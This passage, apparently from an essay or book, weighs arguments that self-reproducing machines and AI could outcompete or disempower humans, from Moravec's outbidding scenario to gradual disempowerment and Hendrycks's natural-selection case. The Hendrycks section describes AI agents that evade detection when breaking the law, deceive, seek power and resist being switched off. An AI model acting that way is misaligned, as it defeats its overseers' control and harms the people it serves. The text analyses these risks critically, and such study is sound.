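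Computer viruses had already escaped onto other people's machines, and in 1988 one program brought computers to a standstill at many American universities and laboratories. Viruses run without the owners' permission, and nobody chooses which of them will spread, so the selection among them is largely uncontrolled. But Farmer and Belin point out that viruses evolve mainly through human programmers. Random changes to their code are almost always destructive. Researchers can arrange viruses in family trees because programmers borrow from earlier viruses, much as cornet makers borrowed from earlier cornets.

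Tierra's programs therefore produced their own variation inside an isolated environment. Computer viruses spread outside such environments, but nearly all their variation comes from people. Viruses that disguise themselves are only a partial exception. In a common design, each copy encrypts its main code differently so that antivirus software can't look for a fixed pattern. But because each new copy gets a new disguise, it does not inherit one that worked, and selection cannot accumulate improvements in the disguises.

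Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls computer viruses the closest analogue to AI that has "gone feral", meaning AI that spreads and evolves without human control. He finds their history fairly reassuring because, over decades of attackers and defenders outdoing each other, defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. But people had to write those viruses, so their history is weaker evidence about programs that could produce useful variants by themselves.

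Language models may weaken this limit, because they can change a program in ways that usually leave it working. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at Sakana AI and MIT used a language model to write Core War programs, evolving each new program to beat the earlier winners. Over successive rounds, the programs generally did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Separate runs also produced programs that behaved similarly but had different code. The researchers set the test and the programs ran only inside a simulated machine, but people no longer had to write each variant.

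People have attempted something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware designed to use a language model to rewrite its own code to help it avoid detection. They judged that it was still in development and could not yet break into a victim's network.

### Farmer and Belin on successors

J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, was one of the scientists who had warned Ray about brittle code, but his own predictions were far bolder than Ray's. In an essay published in a conference volume in 1991, he and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that a new class of artificial organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, and that this would be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings. The journalist Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, a history of the field, thought the essay's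 summary was perhaps the most striking description of new technology at Los Alamos since the atomic bomb.

According to the argument that technology can compete with humans, people will have an economic reason to build self-reproducing machines, which would be very useful for tasks such as mining the Moon. At first people will improve the designs, as they do with cars. This kind of evolution can be much faster than biological evolution because designers can pass on an improvement as soon as they think of it. As the machines become more intelligent, they will gain control over their own designs. They may eventually equal or surpass people, which "may engender competition with humans".

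The essay's argument is weakest where control passes from people to machines. A mining company has good reason to want machines that reproduce, but that doesn't mean it wants machines that decide what their descendants will be like. It might hand over design work to save money while still choosing which designs to build. Computer viruses and mutating Core War programs don't help settle this, because neither deliberately redesigns itself. The essay also doesn't specify which resource people and machines would compete for.

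Farmer and Belin were most worried about weapons. They argue that once self-reproducing war machines exist, people might be unable to dismantle them even if they agree to do so. This part of the argument doesn't require the machines to be smarter than people. Armies also have a clearer motive than mining companies to build machines that keep working when their owners can't reach them.

Farmer and Belin are much warmer toward peaceful successors. They write that no species has lasted forever, and that if we do the job well, the beings that replace us may be "glorious, enlightened creatures". They think rejecting artificial life without deeper thought would be shallow and self-centered. But the fact that species usually die out is no reason to hasten our own extinction, just as the fact that everyone dies is no reason to neglect one's health. Farmer and Belin also assume, without argument,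 that the successors looking back on us will be conscious, though George Eliot had already imagined successors that were not.

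## Hans Moravec's forecast that robots would outbid humans

Farmer and Belin expected people and machines to compete but never specified what for. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, named matter, energy and space, and described how machines could legally take them by outbidding people.

### From workers to bidders

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that life began as clay crystals and that genes later took over from them. Moravec thought a second "genetic takeover" was under way. Culture passes information between generations without genes, but it still needs people to carry it. Moravec argued that it would stop needing them once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser remarked that Moravec wanted to redraw the tree of life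 so that its main division would be between organic and inorganic life.

The economic argument came later. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade from 2000, ending with human-level machines in the 2030s. The last steps of the argument come from his book *Robot* (1999), in a passage that Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted at length. Together they run:

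1. Cheap, capable robots take over so much work that the working day would have to shrink almost to zero to keep everyone employed. For a time, people make a living by selling services to one another.
2. Robots take over management and research too, so that whole companies run without human workers.
3. These companies compete with one another for matter, energy and space, which drives up the price of all three.
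4. The price rises beyond what people can pay, and they are "squeezed out of existence".

No robot attacks anyone. The harm to people is a side effect of rivalry among the companies.

The third step is compatible with the 1993 essay, even though prices fall in the essay and the danger is that robots fill warehouses with goods that people without incomes can't buy. Cheap robot labor can make shirts cheaper while the land used to grow cotton becomes more expensive because so many companies want it. People can manage with few shirts, but they need land to grow their food.

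If people had no money to buy the companies' products, the companies might still sell to each other. *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two can trade forever without a human customer. Human owners could still demand dividends, but the essay removes them by supposing that robots own the companies. That would require a change in the law as well as in technology.

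### A long retirement

Moravec predicted this outcome for a completely free market, but he knew that governments tax and regulate. In the 1993 essay he expected voters to tax the robot industries and pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He also mentioned the engineer James Albus's proposal to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. In Moravec's scenario, robots would have no vote, people would build corporate law into the companies' software, and law-abiding companies would jointly suppress any that broke it.

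On Earth, then, people would still decide which companies survived, because companies would need human customers to pay them. Moravec saw two weaknesses in this arrangement. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive companies away. Companies would also come to understand their customers well enough to manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers", and customers manipulated in this way would do little to check the companies' behavior.

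Moravec expected selection to be uncontrolled in space. Companies cut off from their customers would redesign themselves, and the laws built into them would matter less and less. Those that fell behind would probably be "eaten" for their materials. Each company would have a "constitution" of basic principles, which others could copy in part, and the more effective constitutions would spread.

Moravec welcomed these successors. The publisher's description of *Robot* quotes him calling intelligent machines "children of our minds" that will share our goals and values. But if constitutions evolve as he describes, the values that last will be those that help their holders compete, whether or not they are ours. He expected decency to be among them, because beings with very long memories would prefer trustworthy partners. This preference is a good reason to deal fairly with useful partners, but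 a much weaker reason to be kind to people who have nothing to offer.

### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec claimed that species almost never survive meeting a superior competitor. As an example, he wrote that ten million years ago the sea separated North and South America, and marsupials populated the south. When the land bridge at Panama rose, northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, wiped out almost all the marsupials in a few thousand years.

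The outcome was indeed lopsided. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of South America's mammal genera (groups of closely related species) now descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 percent of North America's have southern ancestors. But Moravec gets many details wrong. South America's sloths, armadillos and native hoofed mammals were placentals too. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* cites evidence that animals crossed before the land bridge was complete, and ground sloths had reached North America by about nine million years ago.

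The replacement also took millions of years. In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) analyzed nearly 20,000 fossil finds and estimated that the number of native genera in South America fell by 52 percent in the Pliocene, between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago. Mammals moved in both directions at similar rates, and the northern immigrants did not diversify significantly faster than the southern ones. The exchange was uneven because so many southern natives died out, which left fewer to go north.

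It is much less clear that competition killed them. South America's main mammalian predators, the sparassodonts, were close relatives of marsupials and seem the best candidates for Moravec's story. Yet Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, found little overlap (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) between the climates in which the sparassodont saber-tooth *Thylacosmilus* and the saber-toothed cat *Smilodon populator* lived. Overlap with a second cat, *Smilodon fatalis*, was 0.34, but nobody has found that cat in Argentina, the only place where *Thylacosmilus* is known to have lived. These comparisons rest on 28 fossils from the three species, so they are weak evidence on their own, though earlier studies also found no signs of competition.

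The climate of southern South America was becoming cooler and drier at the time. Carrillo and his colleagues also mention a meteorite impact in the Pampas just before many animals there disappeared. The best evidence for Moravec concerns predation, which is different from being outbid. A press release from the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute (2020) suggests that northern carnivores hunted more efficiently, perhaps because of their teeth or larger brains, and that many native mammals could not survive them. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo called the story of less competitive southern mammals oversimplified and said that several causes probably combined. Most of the fossils come from the temperate south, so the tropics may have had a different history.

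Even a perfect example of competitive exclusion among mammals would leave open how far the needs of people and robots overlap.

### Joy's warning and the replies

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was already alarmed when he read *Robot*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had given him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted an argument that people would come to depend on machines so much that switching them off "would amount to suicide". The argument turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument, and he found that Moravec, a leading roboticist, supported it.

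Joy saw human extinction in what Moravec had treated as an inheritance, and thought people should try to prevent it. He worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves. He therefore proposed relinquishing the most dangerous work in all three fields, and even some of the knowledge behind it. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the treaty of 1972.

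The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. Biological weapons also have no ordinary customers, whereas companies would buy Moravec's robots openly because they are useful. Joy acknowledged this difficulty and wrote that verification would have to work on an unprecedented scale.

The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That may well be true, but people can also get used to a gradual change that eventually harms them, such as a rent that rises until they can no longer pay it. Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government and drive the work underground, so he preferred narrow bans.

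John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to Joy in a chapter of *The Invisible Future*. They agreed that he was no Luddite and compared him to Einstein and Oppenheimer, insiders who had warned about nuclear technology. But they objected that Joy projected the technology forward while leaving out society, which changes at the same time and can resist. This is a good objection to treating Moravec's forecast as inevitable, though it doesn't establish whether society will respond in time.

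Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, saw little in the history of artificial intelligence to support Moravec's forecast. Moravec's timetable has since proved wrong. He expected robots that could clean a house by about 2010 and broadly capable reasoning only in the 2030s, but the reasoning is arriving first. Office workers may therefore face step 1 before cleaners do.

### Why comparative advantage may not be enough

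Economists usually answer step 4 with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if robots are better at everything, people can still gain by specializing in whatever they are least bad at, because a robot doing one job can't do another at the same time.

Suppose a person can grow 2 kilograms of grain in a day or mend 4 shirts, and needs 1.5 kilograms of grain a day to live. A robot can grow 100 kilograms or mend 100 shirts. Land is free, and there are few robots. A robot gives up 1 kilogram of grain for each shirt it mends, while the person gives up only half a kilogram.

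At 0.75 kilograms of grain per shirt, the person earns 3 kilograms by mending 4 shirts, instead of growing 2 kilograms. The robot's owner gives the person 3 kilograms, but the robot grows 4 kilograms more than if it had mended the shirts itself. The person and the owner are each 1 kilogram better off. Making the robot ten times better at both jobs would not change this, because it would still give up 1 kilogram of grain for each shirt it mended.

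Now let companies build as many robots as they like, and let land run short. Anyone who farms, person or robot, needs a plot. Each robot also runs on solar panels that cover a quarter of a plot. If we ignore the cost of building robots, the new prices follow:

- Rent. A farming robot uses one and a quarter plots and harvests 100 kilograms. Companies bid for land until they only break even, so the rent reaches 80 kilograms per plot per day. A person who could harvest 2 kilograms can't pay it.
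- Mending. Running a robot costs a quarter of the rent, or 20 kilograms a day. It mends 100 shirts, so competition lowers the price to 0.2 kilograms per shirt.
- The human wage. The person still mends 4 shirts a day and now earns 0.8 kilograms, about half of what is needed to stay alive.

The person still has a comparative advantage in mending and gains from trade, since 0.8 kilograms is better than nothing. But the principle implies only that people will do better by trading than by not trading, not that they will earn a living wage. Someone who refused to trade could grow 2 kilograms in the first case, but has nowhere to grow anything in the second.

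Better robots could leave humans worse off. If engineers shrink the panels to a ninth of a plot, the rent rises to 90 kilograms, running a robot costs 10, and the human wage falls to 0.4. As with the R* rule, the outcome depends heavily on how little of the scarce resource each side needs.

The example also shows how rent could save people. A person who owns one plot receives 80 kilograms a day in rent, enough to feed 53 people, and even a fiftieth of a plot brings in 1.6 kilograms, just enough for one. So only people who own almost nothing and receive no share of what others own would starve.

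### Horses

Something similar happened to working horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), reports that their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and roughly 3 million by 1960. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to cover its feed.

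Horse use peaked some seventy years after the first passenger railways. Trains replaced horses on long journeys but created more work for them at each end, hauling goods and passengers to and from the stations. Motor vehicles could do that work too. Earlier machines increased the demand for human labor, which is encouraging, but in 1900 there was equally good evidence that machines increased the demand for horses.

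The analogy with horses fails on ownership and political power, where Moravec expected people to be safest. Horses didn't own the fields that fed them or shares in tractor companies, and they couldn't vote to tax tractors. Their owners decided how many to breed, and bred fewer when horses became unprofitable. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and they own nearly all land and companies.

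But they own them very unequally. Most people live mainly on wages and have little else, so the vote would matter more to them than property.

### The wage debate since 2025

Recent economic models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether AI replaces human labor or makes it more productive. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) expresses this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is infinite, AI and human labor are interchangeable, and AI displaces workers. If it is below 1, production needs both, and more AI can hold human wages steady or raise them. The second case is the best economic reply to Moravec, but it requires some human contribution to stay necessary, such as legal responsibility or companionship that customers want from a person.

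*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts that wages will rise while AI assists people and fall to zero once it replaces them completely. Its equation doesn't support the prediction that wages will fall to zero. The equation makes the human wage proportional to L^(β−1), where L is the amount of human labor and β is normally between 0 and 1. The exponent is therefore negative, and the wage rises as human labor becomes scarcer. If β is 0.5, cutting human labor to a quarter doubles the wage. The equation also assumes that production always needs some people, so it can't be used to conclude that production will need none.

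*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers whom AI can replace from workers whom it can't. During the transition, the wage of the replaceable workers equals the price of the AI that does the same job, as it did for the person mending shirts. The model holds the cost of a unit of output constant, so when AI gets cheaper, the wages of the workers it can't replace must rise on average. The conflict in this model is therefore partly between groups of people.

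People may lose out even if they remain better at the work. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which humans keep their advantage in skill, but AI becomes much better at coordinating large groups. Huge AI firms then undercut the small firms that employ people, the small firms disappear, and human wages fall to the "outside option", meaning whatever workers could get without such a job. If land and energy are also becoming more expensive, the outside option may be shrinking.

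*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an estimate by the researcher Matthew Barnett of a roughly 33 percent chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 percent chance that they will within a century. It attributes these odds to economic models, but the odds also depend on someone's judgment of how likely the models' assumptions are. Wages could fall this low even in a rich society. The same discussion considers economic growth of 25 percent a year or more, at which output doubles about every three years. A small share of that output would support everyone, provided they had access to it.

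### Would institutions still serve people?

Moravec relied on governments to secure that share. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments might stop doing so even if no AI system seizes power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably satisfied. If AI does their work, the government has less reason to satisfy them, and formal controls such as voting may weaken too.

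Moravec's own examples illustrate the concern. He pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labor support the citizens, to show that people can live happily without having to work. But those governments don't depend on taxing their citizens' wages, and citizens can't vote their rulers out, so the generous benefits last only as long as the rulers choose to pay them.

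Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the oil income in a public fund. Rich countries also support people long after they retire. Both facts suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. They are not conclusive, because Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners have children and neighbors in the workforce who expect to retire too.

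*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, observing that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. If losing power means that institutions decay, progress might stall before people became unnecessary, because AI development needs functioning courts, power grids and chip factories. But the account given by Kulveit and his colleagues doesn't require institutions to collapse, since a court or a power company could work well while mainly serving AI-run firms.

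In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument and knows of no good solution. He thinks the problem is especially hard for anyone who rejects, on principle, every collective method of steering the future. Moravec's example shows why. His communities lose their companies by overtaxing them, and no country can safely act alone if its tax base can leave in the same way. A tax on land would partly avoid this, because companies can't move land abroad. In the shirt example, a government could take most of the 80 kilograms of rent and feed everyone with it, though it would still need a reason to do so.

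## How much of the planet's matter and energy technology takes

Moravec describes a future economy in which companies bid against people for matter, energy and space. Technology already uses a great deal of these resources, so researchers can measure how much it takes now and ask what it takes them from.

### Lotka's energy principle

The idea that energy decides contests between species comes from Alfred Lotka, one of the two men who developed the competition equations. Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, started from a remark by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann that living things struggle over available energy, which is energy that can do work. A warm lake holds a lot of heat, but that heat can't drive an engine unless something colder is nearby. *What did Lotka really say?*, a critical reassessment, concludes that Lotka's principle concerns available energy and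 not energy in general.

According to Lotka, when the supply of energy is fixed, the species that uses it most economically has the advantage, much as in the R* rule. When some sources are still unused, a species can also succeed by tapping a new one, which increases the total flow of energy through the living world. He concluded that natural selection tends to make this flow as large as the constraints allow.

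Matter can flow faster through living things without any increase in their total mass. In 1922 American farms could feed about 105 million people. Lotka calculated that if crops grew twice as fast and farmers took two harvests a year, the same fields could feed twice as many people, although the average weight of the standing crops would be no greater. He thought people had sped up the circulation of matter through living things in this way, and might have been "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature".

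The physicist Luís Bettencourt argues in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that the maximum power principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. But he can derive from physics only that every organism needs energy, not that organisms that capture more of it leave more offspring. People in rich countries use far more energy than people in poor ones and have fewer children. Lotka's wording allows for this because he counts only the energy a species directs toward its own preservation, but the principle then predicts little unless we know how the species uses its energy. Lotka also conceded that selection can act only on the variants that happen to arise, and that he had yet to establish what "the constraints" were.

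His second situation matters most for technology. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that technology converts energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). That is roughly half the rate at which land plants store energy in growth above ground, while eight billion people turn over about one terawatt in food. But most of technology's energy comes from coal, oil and gas, which hardly any living thing was using. Burning these fuels harms other species by changing the climate, but it does not take their food, so a rise in technology's energy use is not evidence of competition for energy.

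### Haff's six rules

Peter Haff, a physicist and geologist at Duke University, gave the best-known account of technology as a planetary system. His technosphere includes power grids, factories, farms and computers, and also governments, churches and the people who work in them. He wanted to look at all this from outside, as a geologist looks at a river basin. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, summarized its behavior in six rules:

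1. Inaccessibility. Large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behavior of their human parts.
2. Impotence. Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
3. Control. A person cannot control a technological system that has more kinds of behavior than he has.
4. Reciprocity. A person can interact directly only with systems of his own size. A householder deals with a light switch and a bill, for example, and never with the grid as a whole.
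5. Performance. Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
6. Provision. The technosphere must provide most people with surroundings in which they can survive and function.

The last two rules describe a mutualism that people cannot easily leave. In an interview published by HKW, a Berlin arts center, Haff said that the technosphere depends completely on people, "but we are in its grip". Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* illustrates this with roads, sewers and electricity. People use them from birth, later pay for them, and may end up repairing some of them, so in a sense they work for infrastructure as much as it works for them.

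The rule of control draws on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, but it supports less than Haff concludes from it. To stop the chemical industry from making one particular gas, a government needs a law, inspectors and a way to punish offenders. Nobody can dictate everything the industry does, but a government can enforce such a ban without having a response to everything the industry might do.

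Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, goes further and claims that the technosphere has agency and an intrinsic purpose, which is to survive, though he does not mean that it is conscious or has intentions. He attributes the same purpose to every physical system, so a thunderstorm must have it too. Such a purpose is no reason to think that technology pursues its own reproduction as a tapeworm does, so his claim adds little to the older thesis of autonomous technology.

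### Can institutions steer it?

In the main reply to Haff, *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, Donges, Lucht and two other Earth-system scientists (2017) accept that technology constrains people heavily. For example, an energy company that has paid for coal plants wants its money back, which slows the change to wind and solar power. But they argue that Haff is too quick to conclude that people are weak collectively because they are weak individually. They say governments and other large institutions have "macro-agency", a collective ability to direct and transform large technologies. This ability arises from the actions of many individuals, although the institutions' own rules and history limit it.

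They cite the worldwide ban on CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, and Germany's exit from nuclear power, completed in 2023. Both are good evidence that institutions can reject a particular technology, but weaker evidence about the technosphere's total size. Refrigerator makers switched to other gases and Germans went on using electricity, so neither decision made the technosphere noticeably smaller.

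Haff answers that physical necessity limits what humane principles can achieve. In his view, human well-being requires ever more energy, yet no system can increase its energy use forever. Together these claims would be a serious problem, but the first is doubtful because insulation or a more efficient motor can provide the same comfort with less energy.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If the technosphere includes governments, then a ban on CFCs is one part of the technosphere regulating another, and it is hard to imagine a political decision that could count against Haff's view. Donges and colleagues therefore separate social structures, such as states, from technological ones, such as pipelines, and ask how each affects the other. *Why we can regain agency and how* (technosphere.blog, 2019) instead broadens "technology" to include institutions, and still concludes that people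 can recover their agency. *Anthropocene Adjustments* (Discard Studies, 2016) objects to Haff's comparison with metabolism because the comparison presents work and waste as natural processes and so hides the politics behind them.

### Heavier than all living things

The most quoted measurement comes from *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2020), which compared the weight of everything people have built and still use with the weight of everything alive. It estimated the human-made mass from yearly estimates of materials entering and leaving use since 1900, and the living mass by combining surveys of living things. Plants make up about 90 percent of the living mass. Both totals exclude water.

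In 1900 human-made mass was about 3 percent of living mass. It then doubled roughly every twenty years, while living mass changed much less, and the two met at about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, give or take six years. The margin comes from uncertainties of 16 percent in living mass and 6 percent in human-made mass. The crossover date moves to about 2013 if demolished buildings and other solid waste count as human-made mass, and to about 2037 if living things are weighed with their water. With both changes, it is about 2031.

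Elhacham and colleagues point out that human-made mass comes from rocks and minerals, not from living matter. A gravel quarry and an oak wood compete for land, but not for material. People have roughly halved the mass of plants since farming began, from about two trillion tonnes to one, but they built most of the human-made mass long after much of that loss, so concrete has not replaced forests tonne for tonne.

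Very little of the trillion tonnes is machinery. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that about half is buildings and a third is transport infrastructure, mainly roads. Everything movable, including vehicles, ships, machines, furniture and clothes, comes to about 17 billion tonnes, or 1.6 percent. That is close to the live weight of all animals on Earth, some 20 billion tonnes. The estimates for single categories are rough, and many could be wrong by a factor of three or more. For example, the estimate for movable equipment that stores, processes and displays information is one billion tonnes, with a fivefold uncertainty either way.

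The same paper has the clearest treatment of growth. A road makes it easier to bring gravel for the next road, so the technosphere speeds up its own construction. The simplest equation for this is

dT/dt = cT

where T is the mass of the technosphere and c is its growth rate. Since 1900 the data fit a c of about 3.6 percent a year, which means doubling in a little under twenty years. A termite mound has no such effect on the building of other mounds, except by keeping termites alive.

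The growth rate c stayed steady through two world wars and a depression, which seems to support Haff, but it must have averaged less than 0.1 percent a year before 1900. At the steady rate seen since then, the technosphere would have weighed only about a tonne in the Middle Ages, when the Great Pyramid alone weighed about six million tonnes. Galbraith and colleagues write that "autocatalysis does not imply autonomy", because c depends on labor, skills, resources and social organization, and could fall to zero or below.

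### Plants and mammals

Farming gives better evidence of competition with nature than concrete does, because crops need the same light, water and soil as wild plants. Ecologists measure this competition as human appropriation of net primary production. Net primary production is the plant matter that grows in a year, minus what the plants use up themselves. Researchers calculate the human share by estimating how much would grow without people and subtracting what is left for other species.

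Suppose a hectare of forest would grow 10 tonnes of plant matter a year. A farmer clears it and plants a crop that grows 7 tonnes a year. He harvests 5, leaving 2 for wild animals, insects and soil life. People have therefore appropriated 8 of the original 10 tonnes, or 80 percent, although they harvested only 5.

Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2007) estimated that people took about 24 percent of potential plant growth on land in 2000. Slightly more than half of that was harvest. Most of the rest was growth prevented by changes people had made to the land, and fires accounted for the remainder. Such estimates depend heavily on the definition. In 1986, Peter Vitousek and colleagues published estimates ranging from a few percent, counting only what people and their animals directly used, to about 40 percent of growth on land, counting everything people had diverted or prevented.

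More technology has not always meant that each person takes more. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues (2013) estimated that the human share rose from 13 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 2005, while the population almost quadrupled. Fertilizer, better seed and machinery let farmers grow much more on each hectare. The extra harvest came partly from fossil fuels, as in Lotka's second situation, and it spared land that wild species would otherwise have lost.

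The result is easiest to see among mammals. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) collected population counts for several hundred wild species and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. They put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes and marine mammals at about 40 million, compared with 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock. The wild figures are uncertain by about a factor of two, with a plausible range of 13 to 38 million tonnes for land mammals. Even at the top of that range, wild species would make up less than 4 percent of the mammal mass on land.

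People and their animals have clearly displaced wild mammals, by hunting as well as by taking land. Whether this means technology has outcompeted nature depends on whether domestic animals count as technology. Haff includes them in the technosphere, and technosphere.blog's *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) suggests that the biosphere is becoming part of it too. Galbraith and his colleagues class cattle with the rest of life. On their definition, the main competitors of wild mammals are other mammals, namely livestock and the people who raise them with the help of machines.

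### Data centers

Data centers come closer than farms or houses to being machines that use resources for themselves, because people don't live in them or eat what they produce. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, and about 485 in 2025, a rise of 17 percent. If world demand grew by about 3 percent in 2025, their share reached roughly 1.7 percent. In 2025 the agency projected that they would consume 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 percent of the world total. These figures cover email, banking and video as well as AI.

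Data centers use 485 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 55 gigawatts. Even counting the heat that power stations waste, this is less than 1 percent of the 20 terawatts that technology converts. But the worldwide share doesn't show local conflicts over electricity, which arise because companies build data centers close together and their neighbors depend on the same power lines.

Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. By then the grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, and in December 2025 the regulator began requiring new data centers to provide their own generating capacity or storage. In January 2026 the Trump administration and several governors responded to rising household bills by urging PJM, which runs the largest American grid, to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new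 power stations. In February two New York legislators proposed pausing permits for new data centers for at least three years.

Data centers' water use is a bigger problem locally than nationally. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 66 billion liters on site in 2023. American farmers draw several times that amount for irrigation every day. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the municipal supply in 2021. Data centers also take up land, and residents in Virginia sued over a plan to build them on some 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield. A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025.

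These are real contests over scarce resources, and a household that pays more for electricity loses out to a company that is buying it to serve customers. Moravec's price argument can begin to apply this way while people still own and use everything involved.

### If nobody wanted the output

A simple way to identify the competitor would be to ask whether the demand would persist if no person wanted the output. If everyone gave up beef, ranchers would stop breeding cattle. If nobody wanted to drive, existing roads would still cover soil for decades, but there would be no demand for new ones. A data center without customers would soon lose electricity too, because its owner would stop paying for it.

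So far, the demand from machines comes indirectly from people. Programs order computing from other programs, but somebody pays for the first program in the chain. Companies also build ahead of demand, and an unwanted data center may occupy a site for years, but investors stop paying when they no longer expect a profit. A program's demand would be independent of people if it earned enough to rent its own servers and kept renting them after everyone had lost interest.

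Cattle are the best candidates on the list for independent competitors. Feral herds already live in Australia without ranchers. If people vanished, every data center would shut down, but some cattle would go on breeding and eating grass that kangaroos could have eaten.

The test has a limitation, because people can want something only because of what others are doing. Two trading firms may each rent faster computers only because the other does, even though both would be richer if neither did. A commuter in a city without buses wants gasoline for a similar reason. The demand is human in both cases, but no single firm or commuter can end it.

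## Dan Hendrycks's argument and the domestication reply

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition like that between the two trading firms will determine what AI systems are like. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he bases a new version of Butler's argument on Lewontin's conditions.

Hendrycks expects many AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to work for many firms and armies. Unlike many forecasts of AI disaster, his argument does not depend on a single all-powerful machine or on a training fault that gives it the wrong goal. An agent that put making paperclips above everything else would do badly against rivals that did not.

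### The argument in steps

1. AI agents will differ, each generation will resemble the one before, and people will copy some agents more than others. Natural selection will therefore act on them.
2. Firms and armies compete, so they adopt whichever agents perform best and give them more and more freedom. What people would ideally want matters less and less.
3. Under such selection, selfish agents spread faster than unselfish ones.
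4. Agents that outdo people at everything will gain nothing by cooperating with them.
5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and people may lose control of their future.

The first step is sound. Even an AI that developers train from scratch resembles its predecessors, because they reuse designs, data and training methods.

For the second step, Hendrycks points to the history of game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, twenty years later, learned by playing against itself. It played far better but was much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up control over which systems they build.

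Hendrycks supports the third step by comparing two business agents. One has instructions never to break the law, and the other has instructions not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so he expects it to do better.

Whether firms do better with an honest or a dishonest agent depends on the fines for fraud and how often regulators catch it. Suppose a fraud earns $100,000 and the fine is $1 million. If regulators catch one fraud in twenty, fines cost an average of $50,000 per fraud, and firms earn more with the dishonest agent. If regulators catch one in five, the average cost is $200,000, and firms are better off with the honest agent.

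### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. A bee that dies defending its hive is selfish in this sense, because the relatives it saves carry much of the same information. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a longer survey, counts as selfish any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense.

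Selfish behavior doesn't require intent. Software that puts clerks out of work behaves selfishly even if nothing in it represents a human being, and so does a program that prints "ouch" and makes its owner reluctant to switch it off.

Defining selfishness this broadly makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. The power loom would also count as selfish, because it spread by putting weavers out of work. Hendrycks also expects AIs to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, which is a much stronger claim. Boudry and Friederich illustrate the difference with cocker spaniels. A spaniel's genes could be described as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders into copying them. That description isn't false, but it gives no reason to fear spaniels.

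### Why kinship and favors would not protect people

Evolution has produced plenty of helpful animals, so Hendrycks asks whether the same causes would make AIs helpful to us.

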